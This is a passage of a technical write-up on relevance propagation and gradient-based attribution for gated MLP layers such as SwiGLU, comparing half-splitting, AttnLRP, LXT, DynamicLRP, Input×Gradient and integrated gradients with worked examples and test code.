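Both groupings compute the same function, with the same output and gradients, so half-splitting violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. You et al. compare half-splitting with leave-one-out scores, the change in output when one input is removed. Setting any of the three factors to zero lowers the product by 24, so all three have the same leave-one-out score under either grouping.

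The uniform rule avoids the problem if we treat the product as one operation with three factors, each receiving 8. These shares equal the leave-one-out scores scaled down to add up to 24. The problem arises when software splits products two at a time, in whatever order the model's code multiplies them.

You et al. then tested whether grouping matters in a trained network. An attention layer computes queries Q, keys K and values V from its input, and normally applies a softmax between two matrix products. Without the softmax, (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal. They built one small network for each grouping, gave both the same weights, and trained them to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, shrunk to 14×14 pixels. Accuracy was 85%.

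The two networks compute the same function, but their relevance scores had a correlation of 0.79 with each other. The correlation between relevance and leave-one-out scores was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients, which depends only on the function, gave identical scores for both networks, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37. An explanation can therefore be invariant to grouping and still disagree with leave-one-out. Grouping alone also cannot explain the near-zero correlations, since both groupings produced them.

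The paper's other comparison uses BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. It tests AttnLRP, which splits relevance equally between attention weights and values, against CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants. CP-LRP is the attention counterpart of signal-take-all. On SST, a set of short reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out is 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB, which has longer reviews, it is 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP.

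You et al. attribute the gap mainly to AttnLRP's softmax rule. CP-LRP uses neither this rule nor the equal split, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Most of the benefit of treating attention weights as constants comes from later layers. Doing so only in layers 7 to 12 gives a correlation of 0.55 on SST, compared with 0.29 for layers 1 to 6. The ranking depends on the measure. When they remove words in order of relevance and compare the two removal curves, AttnLRP scores slightly higher on SST (0.83 against 0.79) and CP-LRP on IMDB (6.75 against 6.36).

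Neither experiment uses gated MLPs. The MNIST networks contain only linear attention and an output layer, and BERT's MLP layers have no gates.

### Three factors in a SwiGLU unit

The objection still applies to SwiGLU, as the following original derivation shows. SiLU(g) is itself a product, σ(g)·g, so a hidden unit has three factors:

h = σ(g)·g·u

Suppose that the identity rule passes any relevance of σ(g) on to g. The gate branch then receives the relevance of two of the three factors, and its total depends on the grouping:

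| How the unit is divided | Gate's share | Value's share | R₁ in the example | R₂ in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU(g)·u, with the identity rule for SiLU | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3.08 | −1.32 |
| σ(g)·g·u, as three equal factors | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2.35 | −0.59 |
| σ(g)·(g·u), halved twice | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1.98 | −0.22 |

In the last row, σ(g) receives half of the relevance, and the product g·u receives the other half, which is split equally between g and u. The gate branch therefore receives three quarters and the value branch one quarter. The grouping g·(σ(g)·u) gives the two branches the same shares.

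The relevance of x₂ changes by a factor of six although the function stays the same. With other weights, its sign can also change. If the value weights are (3, −0.75), then at x = (1, 2) the value is u = 3·1 − 0.75·2 = 1.5, and the three divisions give x₂ relevances of −0.66, 0 and 0.33. GEGLU has the same problem, because GELU is also g multiplied by a function of g.

### Possible replies

The simplest reply is to always use the same factorisation. Software usually computes SiLU as a single elementwise function, and Achtibat and colleagues apply the identity rule to all such functions, so SiLU(g)·u is the natural choice. A fixed convention makes results comparable across models, but it does not justify choosing a share of 1/2 over 2/3.

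A better reason is that σ(g) and g cannot change independently. Counting them as separate factors gives the gate branch two shares of the relevance just because of how we wrote the formula. Arora and colleagues avoid this by holding σ(g) constant, so only g and u can receive relevance, and each gets half however the factors are grouped. Holding g constant and letting σ(g) vary would give the same shares.

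We can also apply Shapley values to the whole unit, with g and u as the players. The calculation uses only the values of the function h(g, u), so writing the gate as SiLU(g) or σ(g)·g gives the same result. Because h is zero whenever g or u is zero, each receives half the relevance. This seems the strongest defence of half-splitting for SwiGLU, but the result depends on the baseline. If g started from 1 instead of 0, with u still starting from 0, the gate's share would fall from 50% to 29%.

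The choice of players matters too, because g and u both depend on the same inputs. Taking x₁ and x₂ as the players, we need the output of the unit for each subset of inputs:

| Inputs present | h |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| x₁ only | 2.19 |
| x₂ only | −1.46 |
| Both | 1.76 |

Averaging over the two orders gives 2.71 for x₁ and −0.95 for x₂, compared with 3.08 and −1.32 from half-splitting. In the bilinear version, the same calculation gives 3.5 and −1.5, the same scores as half-splitting. The two methods agree for any number of bilinear inputs because a bilinear unit is a sum of terms that each involve at most two inputs, and both methods divide every term with two different inputs equally between those inputs. The discrepancy in SwiGLU therefore comes from the sigmoid, which changes as inputs are removed.

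Exact Shapley values for n inputs require the output for 2ⁿ subsets, which is impractical for vectors with thousands of coordinates. They also remove the dependence on grouping only within one unit. You et al. suggest a similar step for attention, where LRP would treat a larger block of operations as one function, but leave it to future work. Anyone who finds none of these conventions convincing can treat α as adjustable and choose it by testing the resulting scores.

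## Carrying relevance through a complete SwiGLU layer

Half-splitting handles only the multiplication inside a gated MLP. To cross the whole layer, relevance must also pass through three weight matrices, the SiLU activation and the normalisation step before the layer. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al.) includes a rule for each of these.

### The backward pass in order

The forward pass is

g = W_g x, u = W_u x, a = SiLU(g), h = a ⊙ u, y = W_d h

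The backward pass begins with a relevance for each coordinate of the output y and works through the same operations in reverse:

1. The epsilon rule carries relevance through W_d. Each hidden unit receives a share in proportion to its contribution to y.
2. Half-splitting gives half of each hidden unit's relevance to a and half to u.
3. The identity rule passes the relevance of a unchanged to g.
4. The epsilon rule carries the relevance of g through W_g and the relevance of u through W_u.
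5. Each input adds up the two amounts it receives.

In the running example, x = (1, 2), g = 2 and u = 1. With a single output weight of 1, the steps give:

| Step | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Through W_d | h: 1.762 |
| Half to each factor | a: 0.881, u: 0.881 |
| Through SiLU | g: 0.881 |
| Through W_g | x₁: 0.44, x₂: 0.44 |
| Through W_u | x₁: 2.64, x₂: −1.76 |
| Sum at the input | x₁: 3.08, x₂: −1.32 |

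The first step has no effect here because there is only one hidden unit. Suppose a second hidden unit contributes −0.5 to the same output, so that y = 1.262. If the relevance of y equals its value, the epsilon rule gives 1.762 to the first unit and −0.5 to the second. The first unit still starts from R_h = h, so the rest of the table stays the same. The inputs then also receive relevance through the second unit.

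With ε = 0, the five steps combine into one formula. For input i and hidden units j,

R_i = x_i · Σ_j (R_j/2) · (W_g,ji/g_j + W_u,ji/u_j)

The divisions by g_j and u_j look dangerous, but R_j contains both as factors. Let c_j be the relevance that hidden unit j receives per unit of its value, so that R_j = c_j·SiLU(g_j)·u_j. Since SiLU(g)/g = σ(g), the denominators cancel:

R_i = x_i · Σ_j (c_j/2) · (σ(g_j)·u_j·W_g,ji + SiLU(g_j)·W_u,ji)

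In the example, c = 1, and

R₁ = 1 · 0.5 · (0.881·1·1 + 1.762·3) = 3.08

R₂ = 2 · 0.5 · (0.881·1·0.5 + 1.762·(−1)) = −1.32

The two add up to 1.762, as the formula requires. Summing x_i·W_g,ji over the inputs gives g_j, so the first term adds up to half of R_j. The corresponding sum in the second term gives u_j, so that term adds up to the other half.

### The same result from a modified gradient

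The formula closely resembles the ordinary derivative of h with respect to x_i, which is SiLU′(g)·u·W_g,i + SiLU(g)·W_u,i. To get the relevance formula, we replace SiLU′(g) with σ(g) and halve the whole expression. We can therefore compute the relevance by running ordinary backpropagation with these two changes and multiplying the resulting gradient by the input.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that this works for every rule in AttnLRP. Their proofs write the relevance of each neuron as its activation z times a modified gradient d. In a linear layer, the chain rule gives

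d_i = Σ_j w_ji·d_j, where d_j = R_j/z_j

Multiplying both sides by z_i gives the epsilon rule with ε = 0. Linear layers and additions therefore need no changes. For an activation function, the software computes φ(g) as g·[φ(g)/g], and backpropagation treats the bracketed factor as a constant. The product needs the same rewriting that MambaLRP uses, which halves its gradient without changing its value.

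For a SwiGLU layer, the complete modification takes two lines:

```
def gated_mlp(x):
    g = W_g @ x
    u = W_u @ x
    a = g * stop_gradient(sigmoid(g))       # same value as SiLU(g)
    h = a * u
    h = 0.5 * h + stop_gradient(0.5 * h)    # same value, half the gradient
    return W_d @ h

relevance = x * gradient_of_output_with_respect_to(x)
```

Applying the identity rule to SiLU is therefore the same operation as holding its sigmoid constant, as Arora and colleagues do in circuit tracing.

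Other gated layers need a different ratio φ(g)/g:

| Layer | φ(g)/g | At g = 2 | At g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | σ(g) | 0.881 | 0.502 |
| GEGLU | Φ(g) | 0.977 | 0.504 |
| ReGLU | 1 for positive g, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GLU | σ(g)/g | 0.440 | 50.2 |

For ReGLU and bilinear layers, the ratio equals the ordinary slope, so only the halving step changes anything. For SwiGLU, the ratio and the slope can have opposite signs, because SiLU slopes downward when g is below about −1.28. At g = −2, for example, the slope is −0.091, while the ratio, σ(g), is 0.119. A layer like Kimi K3's, which caps its value branch with a scaled tanh, needs a second ratio for that branch. This second ratio causes no problems because the cap maps zero to zero.

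The modified gradient never divides by g or u, so it needs no stabiliser, like the frozen-gate calculation. It is also faster than the explicit rules. Arras and colleagues timed both approaches on the first 1,000 sentences of their benchmark, using two types of GPU. The median speed-up was 1.83 to 1.98 times for BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times for Llama-3.2-1B.

The modified gradient is also useful without the final multiplication by x. Attribution patching estimates how a model's output would change if one component's activation came from a different prompt. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by an ordinary gradient. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replace that gradient with LRP's propagation coefficients. Like attribution patching, their method needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

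### Normalisation and the residual connection

A transformer adds the output of each MLP to a running vector r, the residual stream. It normalises r before the MLP reads it. RMSNorm, a common choice, divides r by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight:

x_i = γ_i · r_i / rms(r)

With ordinary gradients, the total relevance becomes zero at this step. Doubling r also doubles rms(r), so x does not change. The contributions of the coordinates of r, each computed as r_i times its gradient, therefore sum to zero. Suppose r = (2, 4) and the normalisation scales it to x = (1, 2). The relevances at x are 3.08 and −1.32, and their total is the 1.762 that the layer contributed to the output. At r they become 2.73 and −2.73, which sum to zero.

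Achtibat and colleagues cite a result by Ali and colleagues on the same problem in LayerNorm, a similar operation that also subtracts the mean. In a Taylor expansion at the current input, the bias term absorbs Var/(Var + ε) of the relevance, where ε is the small constant in the layer's denominator. With typical values, this fraction is more than 99%.

Treating the denominator as a constant fixes this. In the example, x is then 0.5·r, and the relevances 3.08 and −1.32 pass to r unchanged. Ali and colleagues proposed this as a heuristic. Achtibat and colleagues derived it from a Taylor expansion around zero, where the cross-terms between coordinates disappear, so each output depends on one input and the identity rule applies.

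The residual connection is an addition, r + y, so the epsilon rule divides relevance between the two terms in proportion to their values. Part of the relevance skips the MLP, and the rest goes through the five steps and the normalisation before rejoining the first part at r. In the modified-gradient version, ordinary backpropagation handles all of this once the denominator is constant.

### Expert routing

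Mixture-of-experts models add another product. For each token, a router selects a few of several MLPs, called experts, and weights their outputs:

y = Σ_e p_e · MLP_e(x), where p = softmax(top-k router scores)

The router weight p_e depends on x, so we must also decide how to divide relevance between p_e and the expert's output. Achtibat and colleagues give half to each. If the expert is a SwiGLU layer, its gate and value then receive a quarter each. Treating the router weight, gate and value as three equal factors would give each a third, so the result again depends on how we group the multiplications.

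The router's half next reaches a softmax. AttnLRP's rule for softmax sends input i the amount

R_i = z_i · (R_pᵢ − p_i · Σ_j R_pⱼ)

where z_i is the router score and R_pᵢ is the relevance of p_i. A hidden bias absorbs the remainder, so the totals before and after the router need not match. The loss is complete when the router selects only one expert. A softmax over a single score always equals 1, the bracket becomes zero, and half of the relevance stops at the router. Achtibat and colleagues describe this effect for saturated softmax layers in general. They do not discuss single-expert routing, where freezing the router weight seems the more sensible choice.

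### What LXT does at a gated MLP

Achtibat and colleagues implemented AttnLRP in a PyTorch library, LXT, which has two variants. The original "explicit" variant passes relevance backward. The "efficient" variant instead passes the modified gradient of Arras and colleagues, and it is the only one the developers still maintain.

LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* derives the modified gradient for an ungated block, W₂·SiLU(W₁x), so it doesn't show how LXT treats SwiGLU. It replaces the slope of SiLU with SiLU(x)/(x + ε), where ε = 10⁻¹⁰, and concludes that only the activation, attention and normalisation need changes. That is correct for the ungated block, but applying the same recipe to a SwiGLU layer would leave out the halving step. The code on the page also has a small error: it stores its result as `x_3` but returns an undefined variable called `output`.

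LXT's instructions for adding new models do cover gated MLPs. The example code applies the identity rule to the activation of `gate_proj`, multiplies the result by `up_proj(x)`, halves the gradient of the product and passes the product to `down_proj`. These three projections are W_g, W_u and W_d in the notation used here, so the code computes the same relevance as the closed formula. The library can make these changes automatically for models with the standard Hugging Face structure. It also stops the gradient through the denominator of the normalisation. The example for this step is labelled RMSNorm but subtracts the mean, as LayerNorm does, so developers should keep the model's own forward computation and change only the gradient.

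The explicit variant requires more changes to a model because LXT has to replace every operation whose gradient differs from a relevance rule, including the addition at each residual connection. Ordinary backpropagation copies the incoming gradient to both terms of a sum, which is correct for a gradient but would double the relevance. The linear rule in this variant also adds its stabiliser of 10⁻⁶ without matching the sign of the output. A small negative output therefore moves closer to zero, and an output of exactly −10⁻⁶ causes a division by zero.

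In the explicit variant, the backward pass starts from the score being explained, because the score's relevance is its own value. In the efficient variant, it starts from 1, and the user multiplies activation by gradient at the end. LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, the package page for version 2.1, shows how to do this at any layer. It lists LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3, and Qwen 2 and 3 among the supported models, but warns that attributions for Qwen 3 lean towards the first token. It also describes LRP as a patented technology that is free only for personal and scientific use.

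### Rules for individual tensor operations

LXT needs new code for each model family. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which avoids this by defining a relevance rule for each basic tensor operation. PyTorch records every operation of the forward pass in a graph to compute gradients. DynamicLRP walks backward through this graph and applies the matching rule at each node. A SwiGLU layer needs no special treatment because it consists of matrix multiplications, an activation and an entrywise product.

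The main obstacle is that PyTorch stores only the values it needs for gradients. An entrywise product stores both factors, since the gradient with respect to each depends on the other. An addition stores neither term, because its gradient with respect to each term is always 1, but a proportional rule needs both. When DynamicLRP reaches such a node, it creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues backward until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing terms. It then calculates the postponed relevance and propagates it through the nodes it has already passed.

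Lee and Millan Arias wrote rules for 47 operations and checked them against the graphs of 15 models, including Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-0.6B and Mamba-130m. The rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 nodes, or 99.92%. The other 25 nodes belonged to two operations, which they consider easy to add. The rules covered all 1,787 nodes in Llama-3.2-1B, which were of 24 types.

Coverage means only that a rule exists for a node, and that rule may be poor. In their example of addition, Lee and Millan Arias divide relevance in proportion to the terms' absolute values. For 3 + (−2) = 1, this gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4, whereas the epsilon rule gives 3 and −2. Both conserve relevance, but only the epsilon rule shows that the second term lowered the sum. A transformer has two residual additions per block, so this choice could change an explanation considerably.

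An operation-level method also follows whatever grouping the programmer chose, so a custom implementation that computes σ(g)·(g·u) would shift relevance towards the gate branch.

DynamicLRP needs a moderate amount of time and memory. In theory, its running time grows with model size at the same rate as ordinary backpropagation, but the promises need extra memory. On a vision transformer, it processed 9.74 images per second, compared with 6.02 for AttnLRP and 59.89 for Input×Gradient, and used 1.6 GB of graphics memory, compared with 0.96 GB for AttnLRP. On VGG16, an older image classifier, it was slower than the LRP library Zennit (21.79 images per second compared with 29.41) and used more memory (2.3 GB compared with 1.4 GB). None of these tests used a gated language model. For a standard SwiGLU transformer, the two-line modification seems simpler and probably faster. DynamicLRP is more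 attractive for unusual architectures that no library supports.

### Faults and their symptoms

Most mistakes in an implementation change the total relevance, and the running example shows by how much:

| Implementation | R₁ | R₂ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.08 | −1.32 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| No halving at the product | 6.17 | −2.64 | 3.52 | 1.76 |
| Slope of SiLU instead of σ(g) | 3.19 | −1.22 | 1.97 | 1.76 |
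| Gradient flows through the normalisation | 2.73 | −2.73 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Efficient variant started from the output instead of 1 | 5.43 | −2.33 | 3.10 | 1.76 |
| Correct, with a bias of 0.5 added to u | 3.30 | −1.10 | 2.20 | 2.64 |

Omitting the halving step doubles the relevance that passes through the MLP. In a real transformer, the total grows more slowly, because part of the relevance follows the residual connection. If a tenth of the relevance that reaches each layer enters its MLP, the total grows by 10% per layer and is 21 times too large after 32 layers. The factor differs between prompts, so dividing every score by a constant doesn't correct the error. The relative scores are also wrong, because relevance is inflated more along paths that cross many MLPs than along paths that skip them. Achtibat and colleagues prove that the same doubling occurs in attention when the epsilon rule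 treats each matrix in a product as if the other were constant.

Biases also change the total, but this is not a fault. In the last row of the table, u rises to 1.5 and h to 2.64. The bias supplies a third of u, so it receives a third of u's relevance, or 0.44. If the bias were −0.5, the inputs would receive 1.32, more than the output of 0.88. Arras and colleagues therefore suggest a sanity check with every bias in the model set to zero. Alternatively, we can multiply each bias by its modified gradient and add the results to the total, which recovers exactly the missing 0.44 in the last row. The original SwiGLU has no biases, but BERT and GPT-2 do.

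The instability of sigmoid gates near g = 0 is harder to detect. The ratio σ(g)/g is about 50 at g = 0.01 and about −50 at g = −0.01, so a tiny change in the input can flip the sign of very large relevance scores. Checking the sum of the scores does not reveal this, because the large positive and negative scores still cancel to the right total. The symptoms are scores far larger than the output and large changes in the scores between nearly identical inputs. SiLU and GELU gates do not have this problem, since their ratios always lie between 0 and 1.

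Achtibat and colleagues show how severe the effect can become in a softmax, using one answer from LLaMA 2-7B to a question about Mount Everest. With AttnLRP's softmax rule, the relevances lay between −4 and 4. With the identity rule at the softmax, they ranged from −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, and the heatmap resembled random noise. Spreading the softmax's hidden bias evenly over its inputs had the same result.

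The two remedies for a sigmoid GLU are to freeze the gate, as in signal-take-all, and to let a hidden bias absorb relevance, as AttnLRP does for softmax. Achtibat and colleagues do not apply the second to gates, but the same expansion gives g a fraction g·(1 − σ(g)) of the gate's relevance. This fraction is 0.24 at g = 2 and 0.005 at g = 0.01, so the relevance does not explode near zero. However, because the bias absorbs some relevance, the total no longer matches the output.

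### A test for one layer

We can catch most of these errors by testing a single layer before explaining a whole model. The test compares the total relevance at the layer's output with the total at its input:

```
x = random input vector, in double precision
v = random vector with the length of y     # gradient from the layers above
y = gated_mlp(x)

before = sum(v * y)
run the backward pass from before
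after = sum(x * gradient(x))

assert y equals the output of the unmodified layer
assert before and after agree to within rounding error
```

A random v is better than a vector of ones because it weights each output differently. If the layer has biases, `after` should include their relevance. Double precision keeps rounding errors from hiding small mistakes. It seems to matter less for the explanations themselves, since Arras and colleagues found that numerical precision had almost no effect on their benchmark results.

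Equal sums do not show which product rule the code uses. With the gate frozen, the running example gives 5.28 and −3.52, which also add up to 1.762. The test should include this example and check for 3.08 and −1.32. For a layer with a sigmoid gate, it should also include inputs that bring g close to zero and check for very large scores.

To find a fault in a full model, we can compare the total relevance from layer to layer. LXT's tutorial *Latent Feature Attribution* has code for reading the relevance at each decoder layer of a LLaMA model. The code divides each layer's scores by their largest absolute value before plotting them, which hides any growth in the total, so we have to sum the scores before that division. The tutorial uses the explicit variant. In the efficient variant, the same code would read a gradient, which we must multiply by the activation to get the relevance.

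Even in a correct AttnLRP implementation, total relevance can change across an attention layer because the softmax rule absorbs relevance. To test the whole model strictly, we can temporarily treat the attention weights as constants, remove their halving step and set all biases to zero. In a model without expert routing, the relevances of the input tokens should then add up to the output score.

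## Using gradients directly: double counting and path integrals

Input×Gradient needs no relevance rules because its scores come from ordinary backpropagation. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that these scores add up to the output in networks built from linear layers and ReLUs, provided that biases also receive scores. This no longer holds when the network multiplies activations together.

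### The excess at a product

In a bilinear unit, h = g·u, the product rule gives

∂h/∂x_i = u·W_g,i + g·W_u,i

Multiplying by x_i and summing over the inputs turns the first term into u·g and the second into g·u. Each branch therefore receives the whole product, and the total is 2h. In the running example, h is 2, but the scores are 7 for x₁ and −3 for x₂, which add up to 4.

Arora and colleagues reach the same result from how the layer scales. Multiplying a bilinear layer's input by a factor multiplies its output by the square of that factor, and for any such function, Input×Gradient sums to twice the output.

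In a SwiGLU unit, the value branch still receives SiLU(g)·u, which is h itself. The gate branch receives g·SiLU′(g)·u. Dividing the sum of the two by h gives

total/h = 1 + g·SiLU′(g)/SiLU(g)

The slope of SiLU is σ(g) + g·σ(g)·(1 − σ(g)), so the ratio simplifies to 2 + g − SiLU(g). It depends only on g, because u cancels.

| g | SiLU(g) | Gate's score ÷ h | Total ÷ h |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.072 | −2.93 | −1.93 |
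| −2 | −0.238 | −0.76 | 0.24 |
| −1.28 | −0.278 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −0.269 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| near 0 | near 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.27 | 2.27 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.24 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 3.928 | 1.07 | 2.07 |

For positive g, the Input×Gradient total is between 2 and 2.28 times h. In the running example, g = 2 and the two values are 6.38 and −2.43, which total 3.94, or 2.24 times h.

For negative g the ratio varies much more. Below g ≈ −1.28, where SiLU slopes downward, the gate's score has the opposite sign to h. With g = −2 and u = 1, for example, h is −0.238 and the gate's score is +0.18. The positive score suggests that the gate raises h, but setting g to zero would raise h from −0.238 to 0. Below g ≈ −2.22, the total score also has the opposite sign to h.

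These errors are large relative to h but small in absolute terms, since h is close to zero when g is very negative. At g = −4 and u = 1, the total is 0.14 instead of −0.07. In a trained network, the doubling at positive g probably matters more.

### One removal or a share of the whole

Whether the factor of two is an error depends on what the scores are supposed to measure. Let g_i and u_i be the contributions of input i to g and u. Removing that input alone from a bilinear unit lowers h by

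g_i·u + g·u_i − g_i·u_i

The first two terms are the Input×Gradient score, so the score exceeds the true effect by g_i·u_i, the input's product with itself. For x₁ in the example, the score is 7 and the true effect is 4, a difference of 1·3 = 3.

The excess is negligible for a small part of the input. In a transformer, an MLP's input vector is a sum of the outputs of many earlier components, such as attention heads. Suppose one of them supplies a tenth of x, so removing it leaves 0.9x. Then h falls from 2 to 0.81·2 = 1.62, a loss of 0.38. Input×Gradient gives this component a score of 0.4, which is nearly right, while halving the gradient gives 0.2. But the scores of ten such components would add up to 4, and removing all ten would lower h by only 2.

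Ordinary gradients therefore estimate well the effect of removing one small component while the others stay. Halved gradients give each component a share of the whole output. No score can do both at a product, because the effects of removing components separately don't add up to the effect of removing them together.

This limits the usual argument for halving. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates double counting with a query of 3·4 = 12 and a key of 3·5 = 15, both computed from the same input of 3. Removing the input lowers their product from 180 to zero, but the gradient estimate of this drop is 360. Halving gives the exact answer here because the input is replaced by zero and both factors come entirely from it. If a different prompt changed the input only from 3 to 2.7, the product would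 fall by 34.2. The ordinary gradient estimate would be 36, and the halved estimate would be 18.

Edin and colleagues call their correction an oversimplification. Dividing by two is too coarse when a component affects one factor much more than the other, as may happen. In the bilinear example with value weights of (3, 0), x₂ affects only the gate. Removing it lowers h from 6 to 3, and the ordinary gradient correctly gives it a score of 3. Halving reduces that score to 1.5.

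### The excess over many layers

As with a missing halving step in LRP, the excess inflates paths through MLPs relative to the residual paths that skip them.

Suppose an output is the sum of x₁, carried by a residual connection, and the SwiGLU unit h. At x = (1, 2), the output is 1 + 1.762 = 2.762, and the residual path supplies 36% of it. Input×Gradient assigns 1 to the residual path and 3.94 to the gated path, so the residual path's share falls to 20% of the total attribution.

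The distortion grows with depth. Double counting multiplies the relevance of a path that crosses k bilinear MLPs by 2^k. If a tenth of the relevance at each of 32 layers should go through the MLP, then 3.4% should skip every MLP. Without halving, that share falls to 0.16%, and the average number of MLPs on a path, weighted by relevance, rises from 3.2 to 5.8. This calculation assumes the same positive fraction at every layer, but in a real model the fractions vary and can be negative.

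It also assumes that the normalisation before each MLP passes relevance on unchanged, whereas ordinary gradients reduce the total to zero there. In the running example with r = (2, 4), the scores 6.38 and −2.43 at x become 5.59 and −5.59 at r. These sum to zero, so the doubling is no longer visible in the total, but the scores are still about twice as large as the 2.73 and −2.73 obtained with the product rule corrected. Correcting only the normalisation can therefore make the result worse, because the doubled total is no longer reduced to zero and grows from layer to layer.

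### Rescaling the gradient

Mehri and colleagues correct both problems in vision transformers. LibraGrad treats the denominator of each normalisation step and the sigmoid inside SiLU as constants, and halves the gradient at the SwiGLU product. Inside a gated MLP, this modified gradient reproduces LRP with half-splitting. In attention, LibraGrad instead sends the whole gradient through the values and none through the attention weights.

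Their proof shows that the scores are complete, meaning that they add up to the output, when the two branches' terms are scaled by any coefficients a and b that add up to one. This is the same freedom as the choice of α. They choose one half for each to balance the gradient between the branches. They also prove that if one branch does not satisfy completeness, a method can restore completeness by using only the other branch, which is why they freeze the attention weights.

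Mehri and colleagues then left out each correction in turn on EVA2-S, a vision transformer with SwiGLU layers. One test removes image patches, most relevant first, and measures how quickly accuracy falls. The other measures how well the relevance map matches the outline of the object. Higher scores are better in both:

| Version | Patch removal | Match with object |
|---|---|---|
| All corrections | 71.7 | 79.4 |
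| No halving at the SwiGLU product | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary slope of SiLU | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| No correction for normalisation | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| No corrections | 48.0 | 51.5 |

This is direct evidence about the gated MLP, since the second row changes nothing else. Leaving out the halving lowers the score by 4.7 points in the first test and 8.3 in the second, where it is the largest drop from omitting any single correction. The slope of SiLU hardly matters. Mehri and colleagues suggest that activations often operate in saturated regions, where the slope and the ratio SiLU(g)/g are nearly equal. The ratio table is consistent with this, because for positive g the slope adds at most 0.28 to the factor of two.

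The experiment covers one vision model and does not test a frozen gate. The underlying attribution method, FullGrad+, sums relevance maps from every layer. Unhalved gradients give too much weight to maps from early layers, so FullGrad+ may benefit more from halving than a method that uses only the scores at the input.

For language models, Edin and colleagues propose Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). It halves the gradient at the MLP's gate product and at two products in attention, and treats the normalisation denominator as a constant. It also recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature in the backward pass. The higher temperature is meant for cases where several positions carry the same information, so changing the attention to one has little effect because the others compensate.

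GIM does not change the slope of SiLU, so its scores in the running example add up to 12% more than h.

Each part was tested by replacing input tokens, in order of relevance, with the embedding of a space and recording the average fraction of the output lost. The tests covered five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on six datasets. Removing the halving step lowered this score in all 30 model-dataset combinations, and the average fell from 0.67 to 0.36. The test removes all three halvings together, so it doesn't measure how much the MLP's gate product contributes.

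Some of their results also fit the prediction that correcting only the normalisation can make attributions worse. For Qwen-2.5 3B on a hate-speech dataset, ordinary gradients scored 0.53. Freezing the normalisation lowered the score to 0.18, and adding the halving step brought it back to 0.50. On that dataset, freezing the normalisation alone lowered the score for four of the five models. But it helped in other cases, such as Llama-3.2 1B on yes/no questions, where the score rose from 0.18 to 0.50.

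These tests remove many tokens in sequence, so they favor scores that reflect joint effects. They are less informative about patching one small component, where the unhalved gradient is better justified for a single product. Work on circuits nevertheless uses halving for individual components, as in *RelP* and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). The latter combines the half rule with a modified activation gradient to score components by the difference between two prompts.

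### Integrated gradients on one unit

Instead of rescaling the gradient at the current input, integrated gradients averages it over a path. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the method in 2017. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x̄ to the input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x̄ + t·(x − x̄)) dt

The integrand, summed over the inputs, is the rate at which f changes as t increases. Integrating it from 0 to 1 gives the total change, f(x) − f(x̄), so the scores are complete for any differentiable function. A gated unit without biases is zero at x̄ = 0, so its scores add up to h.

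As t goes from 0 to 1 along the path from zero, a bilinear unit has gate t·g and value t·u. The gate's share is the integral of g·(t·u), and the value's share is the integral of u·(t·g). Both equal g·u/2 because t averages one half. Integrated gradients thus reproduces half-splitting exactly, with scores of 3.5 and −1.5 in the example.

In a SwiGLU unit, the value receives u times the average of SiLU between 0 and g:

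Value: u · (1/g) · ∫₀^g SiLU(s) ds

Gate: h minus the value's share

At g = 2 the average is 0.781, compared with 1.762 at the end of the path. The value therefore receives 44% of h and the gate 56%. The gate gets more than half because SiLU curves upward. It stays low for much of the path, which reduces the credit of the value that it multiplies. Passing the two shares on to the inputs gives

R₁ = 0.49 + 2.34 = 2.83

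R₂ = 0.49 − 1.56 = −1.07

For positive g, the gate's share stays close to half (55% at g = 1 and 54% at g = 4). For negative g it falls quickly, to 8% at g = −2 and −154% at g = −4, where the path has crossed the minimum of SiLU. The share changes sign at about g = −2.2, compared with −1.28 for Input×Gradient, so the sign change still occurs with averaging, but at a more negative g.

Integrated gradients could also serve as a local product rule that does not depend on how the code groups the multiplications. The two formulas above would split the relevance at each hidden unit, and LRP would handle everything else. This would need no extra backward passes, because the average of SiLU depends only on g and could be tabulated. This extension is original, and its effect on faithfulness is untested.

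### What the path costs in a deep model

Software approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient at a few points. With n points at t = 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, the total for a bilinear unit is (1 + 1/n)·h. One point gives Input×Gradient, with a total of 2h. With eight points the total exceeds h by 12.5%, and with fifty by 2%. Placing each point in the middle of its interval is more accurate. With this placement, a single gradient at x/2 gives exactly h for a bilinear unit and 94% of h in the SwiGLU example.

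Integrated gradients needs a separate backward pass for each point on the path, while GIM needs only one in total. Edin and colleagues report that integrated gradients took about half a day per dataset on an A100 GPU in their circuit experiments.

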